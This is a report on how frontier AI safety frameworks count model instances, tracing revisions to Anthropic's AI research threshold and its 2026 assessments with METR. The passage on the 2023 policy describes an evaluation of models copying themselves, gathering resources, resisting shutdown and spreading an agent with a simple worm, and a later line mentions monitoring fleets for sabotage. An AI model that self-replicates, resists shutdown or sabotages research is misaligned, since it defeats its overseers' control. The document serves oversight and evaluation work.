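# How frontier safety frameworks and safety cases treat the deployment of many instances of one AI model

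## What it means for a threshold to count instances

Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which AI developers name the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and commit to safeguards for any model that reaches them. Developers and outside researchers also write safety cases, which argue that a particular system is safe enough to use. Both usually refer to "the model", in the singular. But a company that deploys a model runs thousands or millions of copies at once, and a thousand copies working on one project may be able to do things that one copy cannot. Whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore depend on how many copies the threshold covers. Some published thresholds concern a single copy, some concern as many copies as a given budget would buy, and others concern a result, regardless of how many copies produced it.

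### One model, many instances

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the instructions, files and earlier output it is working from) and its own task. When two people ask the same chatbot questions at the same moment, two instances answer, and neither has the other's conversation in its context. A *fleet* is all the instances of one model that an operator runs at the same time.

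Developers can run fleets because they pay to train a model only once and can then copy its weights, the file of numbers that training produces, onto any number of machines. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the weights as a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others, though each use still requires computing power. Running one copy also takes far less hardware than training the model, "perhaps only a few dozen chips" according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). So a developer that has finished a large training run already owns the hardware to run a very large fleet.

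Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, of "millions" of copies of a model. Ord calls this number a key parameter for AI governance because it determines how much effect a new model can have on the day it is ready. He expects the number to change because developers now get better answers by letting a model reason for longer on each task. If a model uses 100 times as much computing power per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord notes that one could equally describe this as fewer copies or as the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly. Either way, they do the same total amount of work in a day.

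Even when the hardware is known, the count depends heavily on what one counts. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI roughly estimated how many human workers OpenAI's models amounted to, based on an estimated output of about 19 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Treating a token as equivalent to a fragment of human thought gives about 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do. The models have changed since then, but the width of that interval is a good reason to be cautious about writing "number of instances" into a policy.

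Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools over many steps, make instances even harder to count. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, says that the agent can hand a side task to a "subagent", a new instance that starts with a fresh context and returns only a summary of its work. Subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. By default, 20 can run at once in a session, and there is no cap on the total per session. A person who asks for one piece of work may therefore have 21 instances running without having asked for the extra 20. Claude Code also includes a research workflow that, according to Anthropic, sends agents to search from several angles and gives the user a single report.

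It is not always obvious how to count instances. A finished subagent can resume later with its whole history, and could then be counted as either the same instance or a second one. Some subagents run on a different model from the conversation that started them, so one session may include instances from two fleets. An evaluator who gives a hard task to an agent that can start subagents, and records a pass, may have tested several instances working together rather than one.

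### Frameworks, safety cases and inability arguments

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards or reviews. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the twelve contain *capability thresholds*, levels of a specific ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

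The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes an "if-then" structure in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If a model reaches a capability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must add safeguards. A further threshold determines whether the model with its safeguards is fit for deployment or more training. The number of instances can affect whether the initial "if" condition is met.

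A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long written them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which these hold. They also distinguish a safety case, which covers one system, from a framework, which covers every frontier system a company builds.

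For a model of modest ability, the natural argument is an *inability argument*, that the system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. The developer names some abilities the system would need, then presents tests in which it failed to show them. The strength of the claim depends on what "the system" refers to. This *unit of assessment*, the thing a safety judgement is about, might be an instance, a model, a fleet or a whole company. A test on one instance directly supports only the claim that one instance cannot do something, which is much weaker than the claim that the whole fleet cannot. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case whose scope includes the model's size, its training compute and the fact that anyone with a free account can use it, but not how many instances will run.

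### Four kinds of threshold

Capability thresholds involve the number of instances in four ways. The example sentences here are invented and are simpler than the wording companies use.

A *per-instance threshold* is defined by what a single instance of a model can do, for example "The model can finish, alone, any task that takes one of our junior engineers a week." This kind is the easiest to test, and the result does not depend on prices or the number of chips. For the same reason, it does not reflect whether the company plans to run ten instances or ten million. It also needs a rule about subagents, because "alone" is ambiguous once an agent can start twenty helpers.

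A *cost-bounded threshold* counts any number of instances, up to a stated cost relative to human labour. An example is "For no more than five times what we pay our research staff, instances of the model could do all of the staff's work." This kind of threshold mostly avoids the trouble with subagents. Anthropic charges a subagent's requests against the same usage limits as the conversation that started it, so the cost adds up in one place however the agent has split the work. The drawback is that somebody has to estimate what a large fleet could do, which nobody can find out from a test on one instance.

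An *outcome threshold* doesn't mention the number of instances, because it specifies a result, such as "the company makes three years' worth of research progress in one year, mainly because of AI labour." A few brilliant instances could produce that result, and so could many mediocre ones. Anthropic has used an outcome threshold since July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as progress at twice its earlier pace that is plausibly attributable to AI. Progress is hard to measure because it has no agreed unit, and by the time its pace has visibly doubled, the acceleration the threshold was meant to warn of has already happened. A company can avoid this delay by acting on expected as well as observed progress, but it then relies on a forecast.

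An *uplift threshold* is defined by how much the model helps a person or group to cause harm. For example, the threshold might be that, with the model's help, a biology graduate could make a known pathogen that they could not have made without it. The biology thresholds that METR collected from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are largely of this kind, each naming the sort of person or group that gets the help. The size of the fleet still affects the danger, since a larger fleet can help more people at once, but it need not affect whether the model has crossed the threshold. The number of instances working for a single graduate could affect that, and an uplift threshold can easily leave that number unspecified.

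The number of instances is hardest to avoid in thresholds for AI research. These thresholds largely concern *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, where the developer is the user with the most chips and the strongest reason to run a very large number of instances.

### The largest fleet a budget allows

With a cost-bounded threshold, one can calculate how many instances count. Suppose a company employs S researchers who each cost w per year, an instance costs c per year to run, and the threshold allows AI labour to cost up to k times as much as the human labour.

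The researchers together cost S × w. The budget for AI labour is therefore k × S × w, and a fleet of N instances costs N × c. The fleet stays within the budget as long as N × c is no larger than kSw, so the largest fleet that counts is

N = kSw/c

The figures below are illustrative. They are based on 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, for a total human labour cost of $1 billion a year.

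| Allowed cost ratio (k) | Yearly cost of one instance (c) | Largest fleet that counts (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | $50,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | $10 million | 500 |

Fleets of this size are not fanciful: Amodei's estimate of millions of copies, which Ord cites, is well above the largest of them.

The first two rows differ only in k, the number set in the policy. The model and the company are the same, but the permitted fleet is five times smaller in the second row. In the third row, the model is still the same, but an instance costs half as much and the fleet is twice as large. A company could therefore cross a cost-bounded threshold without any training if it got a discount on chips or served the model more efficiently. Raising researchers' pay could have the same effect, since w is in the numerator.

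The last row is Ord's scenario. If a model needs 100 times as much computing power to reach the required quality, its cost may rise by up to 100 times. An increase that large would shrink the fleet from 50,000 instances to 500, half the number of researchers, so each instance would have to do the work of two researchers.

In the first row, by contrast, there are 50 instances for every researcher, so if the work divided neatly, each would need to do only a fiftieth of a researcher's work. A model could therefore fall far short of a per-instance threshold ("can do the work of one researcher") and still meet the cost-bounded one. The two thresholds measure different things, so neither is a stricter version of the other.

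The formula's reliability depends on the value of c, which is hard to determine in practice. In Epoch AI's 2025 example, a debugging job that takes an engineer an hour, and costs $50 to $100 in pay, would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. At that rate, 2,000 hours of such work, roughly a working year, would cost $2,000 to $20,000. Using those figures in the formula instead of $100,000 increases the company's fleet to between 250,000 and 2.5 million, though only for jobs like that one.

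### What "the work of one researcher" leaves out

Even if an evaluator establishes beyond doubt that a model can do the work of one researcher, how worried people should be still depends on facts that the finding does not include.

The number of instances a company can run depends on what each one costs. Ord thinks the first human-level AI systems may cost more to run than the people they match. At $2 million a year per instance, the company in the example could replace only half its staff for its entire current wage bill, and the system would be mainly of scientific interest. At $100,000, the same money would pay for 10,000 instances. Ord reports Amodei's estimate that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. At ten times human speed, those 10,000 instances would do as much in a day as 100,000 researchers, if the work could be divided among them.

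*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects the number of copies as a measure of effective capability, partly because the outputs of parallel instances may not be independent. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so ten thousand of them may all make the same mistake. They may also coordinate poorly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that work together efficiently when one calls on another as a tool, with a defined request and reply, but have trouble dealing with each other as lasting peers with no clear hierarchy.

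Researchers can separate the effect of coordination from the effect of number, at least on a small scale. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tests a system of agents that delegate work and share a message board against eight single agents that attempt the same task without communicating. Another copy of the model then reads the eight attempts and submits one. If the organised group does better, the advantage comes from organisation, because both sides have the same number of agents. A safety test that runs one instance measures neither effect, and a test that runs eight isolated instances measures only the effect of number.

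Finally, output need not grow in proportion to N, because some steps have to wait for others and experiments need computing power however many instances plan them. METR (2026) sketched a future research project of its own that would take about 42 days, with about 8 hours of work by agents and the rest spent on human work, running evaluations and review. Making the agents infinitely fast would shorten that project by less than 1%. A cost-bounded threshold could still include all 50,000 instances in the example, while an outcome threshold would reflect only the small change in the project's finish date.

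## Anthropic's research threshold, from one junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has had a threshold for AI research since October 2024. Anthropic has reworded the threshold four times. The original compared AI with one entry-level researcher. The July 2026 wording compares it with every research scientist and research engineer at the company, and limits the cost of the AI labour.

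| Version | Effective from | What would meet the threshold for AI research | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | No firm threshold, only an early guess at one | None |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically faster scaling | Per-instance (on the natural reading) or outcome |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | The same two conditions, now as separate thresholds | As in 2.0 |
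| 3.0 | February 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress into one | Outcome |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of progress | Cost-bounded or outcome |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, with a harder comparison for the doubling | Cost-bounded or outcome |

Anthropic's (2026) log of policy updates lists no change to the research threshold in versions 3.2 and 3.3, published in April and May 2026.

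### From self-copying to a junior researcher

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) was concerned instead that a model might copy itself onto new machines, get the money to keep running and resist shutdown. It promised stronger safeguards for any model that showed early signs of this ability. The test was a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One placeholder task asked the model to write a simple worm that would spread an AI agent across a small, badly protected network. Evaluators would then add a fresh machine, switch off the old ones and check whether the agent was still running.

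A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Each try had a computing budget of about $1,000, which Anthropic chose to match the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. So Anthropic was already comparing the costs of AI and human labour in 2023, at a ratio of one to one. But the ratio limited only what an evaluator would spend on each try, not how many instances a company might run.

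The 2023 policy mentioned AI research only in some "early thoughts" about a higher level of danger, which described a model whose weights would greatly help a malicious AI development programme. Anthropic added that such models would be hard to evaluate, because it is difficult to predict what "many cooperating AIs with significant resources" could do. The policy had no method for dealing with this problem of many instances working together.

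Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) turned the self-copying threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic made this change because it no longer thought those abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for the stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 also added the first real threshold for AI research, which a model could meet either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

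Effective scaling refers to *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. If a new model performs as well as one trained by the old method with ten times the computing power, its effective compute is ten times higher. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for the best models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It reached this figure by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic set its threshold for dramatic acceleration at two years of such growth in one year, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

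The entry-level condition is most naturally read as a per-instance threshold, with one instance doing one person's job. But the wording doesn't require that. A model that needed 200 instances to do the job, and cost ten times the person's salary, would arguably still have "fully automated" it. Like any per-instance threshold, the condition also doesn't account for how many instances the company plans to run.

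Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the two conditions into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 for the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job and AI R&D-5 for dramatic acceleration. It also dropped version 2.0's wording that "performance on representative tasks" would decide whether a model could do that job. This gave the company more room for judgement and left outsiders less to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left both thresholds unchanged.

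### Three rewrites in 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold. It also wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so relied on judgements more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published a comprehensive rewrite of the policy that no longer included the entry-level researcher threshold.

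Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this threshold with one for AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". This covered energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, although Anthropic said that for now it would evaluate only AI research. The working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The test sets a threshold for the outcome but doesn't specify how many instances would produce it or what they would cost.

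Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) five weeks later. Readers had pointed out that "compress two years into one" could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said that it meant the rate of improvement. This seems to be a fair account of its intentions, since the 1,000-fold figure in version 2.0 was already about results, not how hard or fast anyone worked.

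Version 3.1 also introduced the factor of 5. The threshold would now be met either by the doubling or by models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a cost "within a factor of 5". In its online log, Anthropic describes the April changes as minor and explains only the doubling, but in the policy's own changelog it mentions "some substantive changes". The replacement condition is certainly substantive, because models could meet it without doubling anything. Anthropic doesn't explain in either place why the factor is 5.

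Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, left the replacement condition alone and made the doubling harder to meet.

### Replacing the research staff, within a factor of 5

The replacement condition is that "our models" could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers". Several details of this wording affect which instances count.

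The threshold refers to "models", where version 3.0 referred to "a model". If one model is better at planning experiments and another at writing code, their abilities count together. The assessment therefore covers everything the company could run, which may include several fleets.

The condition also concerns what the models *would be able to* do, so it can hold even if Anthropic dismisses no one and never runs a fleet of the necessary size. Someone therefore has to estimate how well a fleet that may never exist would perform.

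"Fully" and "entire" make the condition strict. A fleet that could do everything except the work of the ten best researchers would not meet it, even if it did the remaining work a hundred times over. This is a weakness in an early warning, because a company in that position would already have automated nearly all of its research.

The cost limit sets k in the previous section's formula, N = kSw/c, where S is the number of researchers, w is the yearly cost of each researcher, c is the yearly cost of an instance, and N is the largest fleet that counts. With k = 5, the illustrative company with 1,000 researchers at $1 million each may count any fleet costing up to $5 billion a year.

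It helps to turn the formula around. Suppose it takes m instances, on average, to replace one researcher. Replacing the whole staff takes m × S instances and costs mSc. The condition holds if

mSc ≤ 5Sw, which simplifies to m ≤ 5w/c

At $1 million per researcher and $100,000 per instance, the models meet the condition if 50 or fewer instances can replace the average researcher, regardless of how many researchers the company employs.

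That result assumes that m stays the same as the fleet grows, which is probably false. Large groups of agents have to divide work, share results and avoid undoing each other's changes. Suppose it takes 40 instances per researcher to replace a team of ten, but 60 per researcher to replace all 1,000 because of the extra coordination. The models could then replace any small team within the budget and still fail to replace the "entire set". An evaluator who tested only small teams would conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold when it had not. The evaluator could also make the opposite error if a large fleet could specialise in ways that a small one could not.

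As the previous section described, a price cut can move a company across the threshold. Suppose it takes 80 instances to replace a researcher. At $100,000 each, they cost $8 million, which is over the $5 million limit. If the company then finds a way to serve the same model for $60,000 per instance, the cost falls to $4.8 million and the condition holds. A change of accounting could also cause a crossing, for example if the company began to include shares in the cost of its staff. A chip shortage could raise c and put a company back under a threshold it had already crossed.

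This makes sense, because a fleet too expensive for any company to run at scale would not speed up research much. A factor of 5 also gives some warning before AI labour becomes the cheaper option. If the price of an instance halves every year, a fleet that costs five times as much as the staff will match their cost in a little over two years.

Google DeepMind has a clause about comparable cost in its own framework, so Anthropic is not alone in reaching for a budget.

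The budget still doesn't determine how many instances there are or how fast they must work. It could cover 500 very capable, expensive instances or 50,000 cheap ones, although monitoring 50,000 for signs of sabotage is a different job from monitoring 500. "Fully substitute" presumably means that the fleet keeps up with human researchers, but Anthropic doesn't say so. The condition also doesn't distinguish a fleet that finishes a year's work in five weeks from one that takes all twelve months.

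The largest gap may be that the policy does not specify whether "costs" include the computing power used for experiments, on which researchers spend heavily. Suppose each researcher's experiments cost $2 million a year and the AI replacement would run the same experiments. If the comparison covers only labour, the limit is $5 million of AI labour per researcher, or 50 instances. If it includes experiments on both sides, the human total is $3 million and the AI total may reach $15 million. Subtracting $2 million for experiments leaves $13 million for AI labour, or 130 instances. Two careful evaluators could therefore agree on what the models can do and still reach opposite conclusions about whether they meet the threshold.

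### From 9-fold to 81-fold

The other way to meet the threshold is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect twice the usual rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", and automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause.

Anthropic explains doubling the rate of progress with an example in which developers, in a normal year, use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate fits two normal years of progress into one, so the scaleup becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An 18-fold scaleup would be only about 1.3 normal years of progress. Effective compute doubles every 3.8 months at 9-fold a year, and every 1.9 months at 81-fold.

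The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of current progress. The increase is much smaller than the jump from 35-fold to 1,000-fold in version 2.0, mostly because the new numbers exclude improvements made after training. Without those improvements, the older baseline would be about 12-fold a year, and doubling that pace would give about 140-fold.

Anthropic distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling progress, warning that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". In the example, suppose computing power still grows 3-fold, because AI researchers can improve algorithms but can't easily make chip factories deliver faster. Suppose also, generously, that doubling productivity doubles algorithmic progress, which raises that factor from 3 to 9. The total is 3 × 9 = 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold, algorithms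 would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. If researchers also have to queue for computing power to run their experiments, that would take far more than three times the productivity.

A company could truthfully report that AI had doubled every researcher's output and still be well short of the threshold.

Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were making no significant contribution to research. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. The two versions can give different results when other sources of progress slow down. Suppose a chip shortage would cut progress from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI's help, but AI kept it at 9-fold. Since a 9-fold gain equals two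 successive 3-fold gains, AI would have doubled the rate, which would satisfy the comparison in version 3.1. It would not satisfy version 3.4, because progress would be no faster than before the shortage.

Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI makes better AI at an ever faster pace. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may just continue. In keeping with this aim, the company now requires that greater acceleration "seems likely", where its earlier wording asked only whether the trend "could lead" to it. The argument is reasonable if speed is the only concern, but in the chip-shortage example AI would be responsible for half of all progress, and people inside the company might understand much less of the research than they used to. The replacement condition could still cover that case if the models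 could do the work of the entire staff.

Because this is an outcome threshold, it doesn't matter how many instances produce the result. Anthropic excludes a doubling that comes from other causes, such as more staff or more computing power. That distinction is clear enough when the extra chips go to training runs, but not when they go to running more instances of an AI researcher. If a company doubles the number of these instances and progress doubles, the cause is both more computing power and more automation, and the policy gives no rule for deciding how much each contributed. The low standard of proof makes this less of a problem, since the attribution to automation only has to be "plausible".

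Anthropic's determination that it had met the threshold depended on the word "expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which the company based that determination on expected future models, not current ones.

### Weapons, and research that runs by itself

By contrast, the same policy's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons does not specify the number of AI instances. It is an uplift threshold, which concerns AI that can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. From version 2.0 to version 2.2, Anthropic assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year, but the threshold in version 3.4 contains no such assumption.

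Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". A model now meets the threshold if a "well-resourced team" could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote describes the team as having millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. This description implies a rough budget. If each instance cost $100,000 a year, a team that spent $5 million on AI could run 50 instances for a year. An evaluator who gave the model one attempt in one conversation would be testing something much weaker than the threshold describes.

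The difference makes some sense, because a terrorist group has to pay for its instances and get past the developer's safeguards, so its fleet will usually be small. The developer owns the chips and faces neither obstacle. It would still be better to state the number of instances in both cases, particularly as agents that start their own subagents become common.

One rule in the policy does depend directly on how a company uses its models. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The reports cover all publicly deployed models, and also internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Since version 3.0, this second group has included, at a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", regardless of the model's test scores.

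Anthropic doesn't define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous". "Large-scale" could mean a hundred instances or a hundred thousand. "Fully autonomous" might exclude a fleet of any size if a person approves its plans once a week. Between scheduled reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than every model it has already analysed. This rule compares one model with another, so if Anthropic expanded a fleet of an already analysed model from 100 instances to 10,000, it could apparently wait until the next scheduled report to cover the expansion.

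### The complaint that the threshold moved

Critics have accused Anthropic of moving its thresholds as its models approached them. Some said of version 2.0 that a company with another year of evidence should have been able to make firmer commitments, not more flexible ones. They can also point to what has happened since. The self-copying threshold became a checkpoint in 2024. Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached it. The harder comparison for doubled progress took effect on 8 July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thinks that models dated one week later had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

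The timing of the changes doesn't prove that Anthropic made them to avoid crossing the threshold. People tend to notice that a threshold is badly worded when a model gets close to it, because only then do they have to apply it to a real case. The entry-level threshold was a poor measure for the reasons given earlier, and "two years in one" was ambiguous. Anthropic also published each change and its general reasons for it. In April 2026 it added a second way to cross the threshold, which a company trying to avoid crossing would have had no reason to do, and in November it announced that it had crossed the threshold.

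Even so, the threshold has fairly clearly become harder to reach. Automating one junior researcher is much easier than replacing the whole staff, and doubling progress relative to a slowing baseline is easier than doubling the fastest pace on record. Anthropic can make such changes without the agreement of any outside party. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose them, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

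Anthropic has also changed what it must do when a model crosses the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under version 2.1, a model that could automate an entry-level researcher required stronger security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans for a model past the research threshold include ambitious security projects and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. An outside expert must also review any Risk Report on such a model if Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. The more demanding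 requirement is now a recommendation that developers make a strong argument that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, either by themselves or in anyone's hands. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone, but it promises that if it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development until it can make such an argument.

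## How Anthropic applied its research threshold in 2026

Anthropic had to apply its research threshold several times in 2026 while still rewriting it. In February, the company asked some of its staff whether one model could do one junior researcher's job. By November, it was judging how fast the whole company would progress, and METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic making its own estimate. Because the unit of assessment changed at almost every step, Anthropic could state on consecutive days in November that its newest model had not met the threshold and that the company as a whole had met it.

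| Date in 2026 | Finding | What the finding is about |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher | One model in one person's job |
| August | AI speeds up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of 2 | The company's research as a whole |
| September | About 30,000 agents are at work at any one time | Part of what the company runs internally |
| 5 November | Progress is about twice as fast as before (METR's estimate) | A series of the company's models |
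| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold | One model |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold | The company's expected rate of progress |

### February: a survey about one junior researcher

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the research threshold. The survey asked whether the model could replace one entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic was running out of other evidence because models were scoring too well on the old tests for the results to be informative. It hoped to develop new ways of assessing research ability, "especially as current methods saturate".

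Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not replace the researcher, but five of the 16 had initially dissented. Even if the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all its researchers with that view would run from about 11% to 59%.

The answer options were also coarse. The lowest was "below 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 45%, their answers would have been unanimous but not reassuring.

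METR reviewed Anthropic's argument and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the answer options and the framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer from one of the 16 people surveyed as a "no".

The question also left unclear, as the threshold did, how many instances of the model to consider. Two respondents who agreed on every fact about the model could give opposite answers if one pictured a single instance and the other pictured forty agents with a large budget.

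Anthropic used this evidence to support a much broader conclusion. Its February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its rewritten policy, assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that only staff can use, and is explicitly "not scoped to a single AI model". For each danger, the report also considers the risk if every AI developer had similar models and practices. But its analysis of automated research focuses on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic judged to be "far from being able to fully automate" the necessary work. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low".

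Extending the result from one junior researcher to the whole company takes two steps. One is inferring that a model that can't do a junior researcher's job can't do the whole staff's work either. This follows if the respondents considered any affordable number of instances, since the whole staff includes the juniors. It doesn't follow if they imagined only one instance, because fifty instances might be able to do work that one can't.

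The other step is that a model that can't fully automate research can't speed it up enough to be dangerous. METR objected to this step because AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it. Suppose researchers spend 60% of their time writing code and 40% deciding what to try, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 6 days of coding and 40 days of deciding what to try, so research moves about 2.2 times as fast. All 16 respondents could still truthfully say that AI hadn't replaced any researchers.

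METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied solely on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic's customers had been free to run as many instances of the model as they could afford, so the lack of such reports is some evidence about fleets, unlike a survey about one job. However, this evidence becomes available only after release, and public reports would not necessarily cover Anthropic's own use of the model.

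Anthropic also had some evidence about its own pace. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied substantially on unpublished material, including the survey, internal research tests, and monitoring for signs of acceleration. The monitoring bears most directly on METR's objection, but outsiders could not check it.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

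By the next report, Anthropic's threshold required it to judge whether its models could replace the entire research staff, or whether progress had doubled, so a survey about one junior job could not settle whether the threshold had been met.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

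Anthropic also used CoBench, a test in which a model diagnoses problems from the company's past research. This is closer to a researcher's daily work than solving programming puzzles. But the conclusions that a score on such a test supports about many instances of a model depend on how many agents attempt each problem.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one instance correctly diagnoses 60 out of 100 problems. If it has a 60% chance on every problem and three instances try each one independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the model instead always fails on the same 40 problems, three instances do no better than one. A 60% score for one instance is therefore compatible with anything from 60% to about 94% for a team of three, if somebody can recognise the right diagnosis among the three candidates.

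The team would cost three times as much, which might still be well within the factor of 5 that Anthropic's policy allows. So any pass mark meant to show that models could replace the research staff should include a number of instances and a cost. It would also need support from other tests, since finding out why an old experiment failed is only part of a researcher's job.

To judge the pace of progress, Anthropic used what it called leading indicators, which are supposed to show acceleration before it appears in finished models. In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research much quicker, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate more likely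 to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, or 1.97 years of normal progress in one year. That is only 11 days of normal progress short of a doubling, and no one can measure AI progress that precisely. METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a summary of its best guess, but it left out the company's own view that the true figure could plausibly be two or more.

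In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major AI safety documents, makes a related complaint about the August report as a whole. He thinks Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

The cause of the acceleration also mattered, because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling only if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

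METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which models can cross while the danger is still small. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by that date.

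### September: about 30,000 agents

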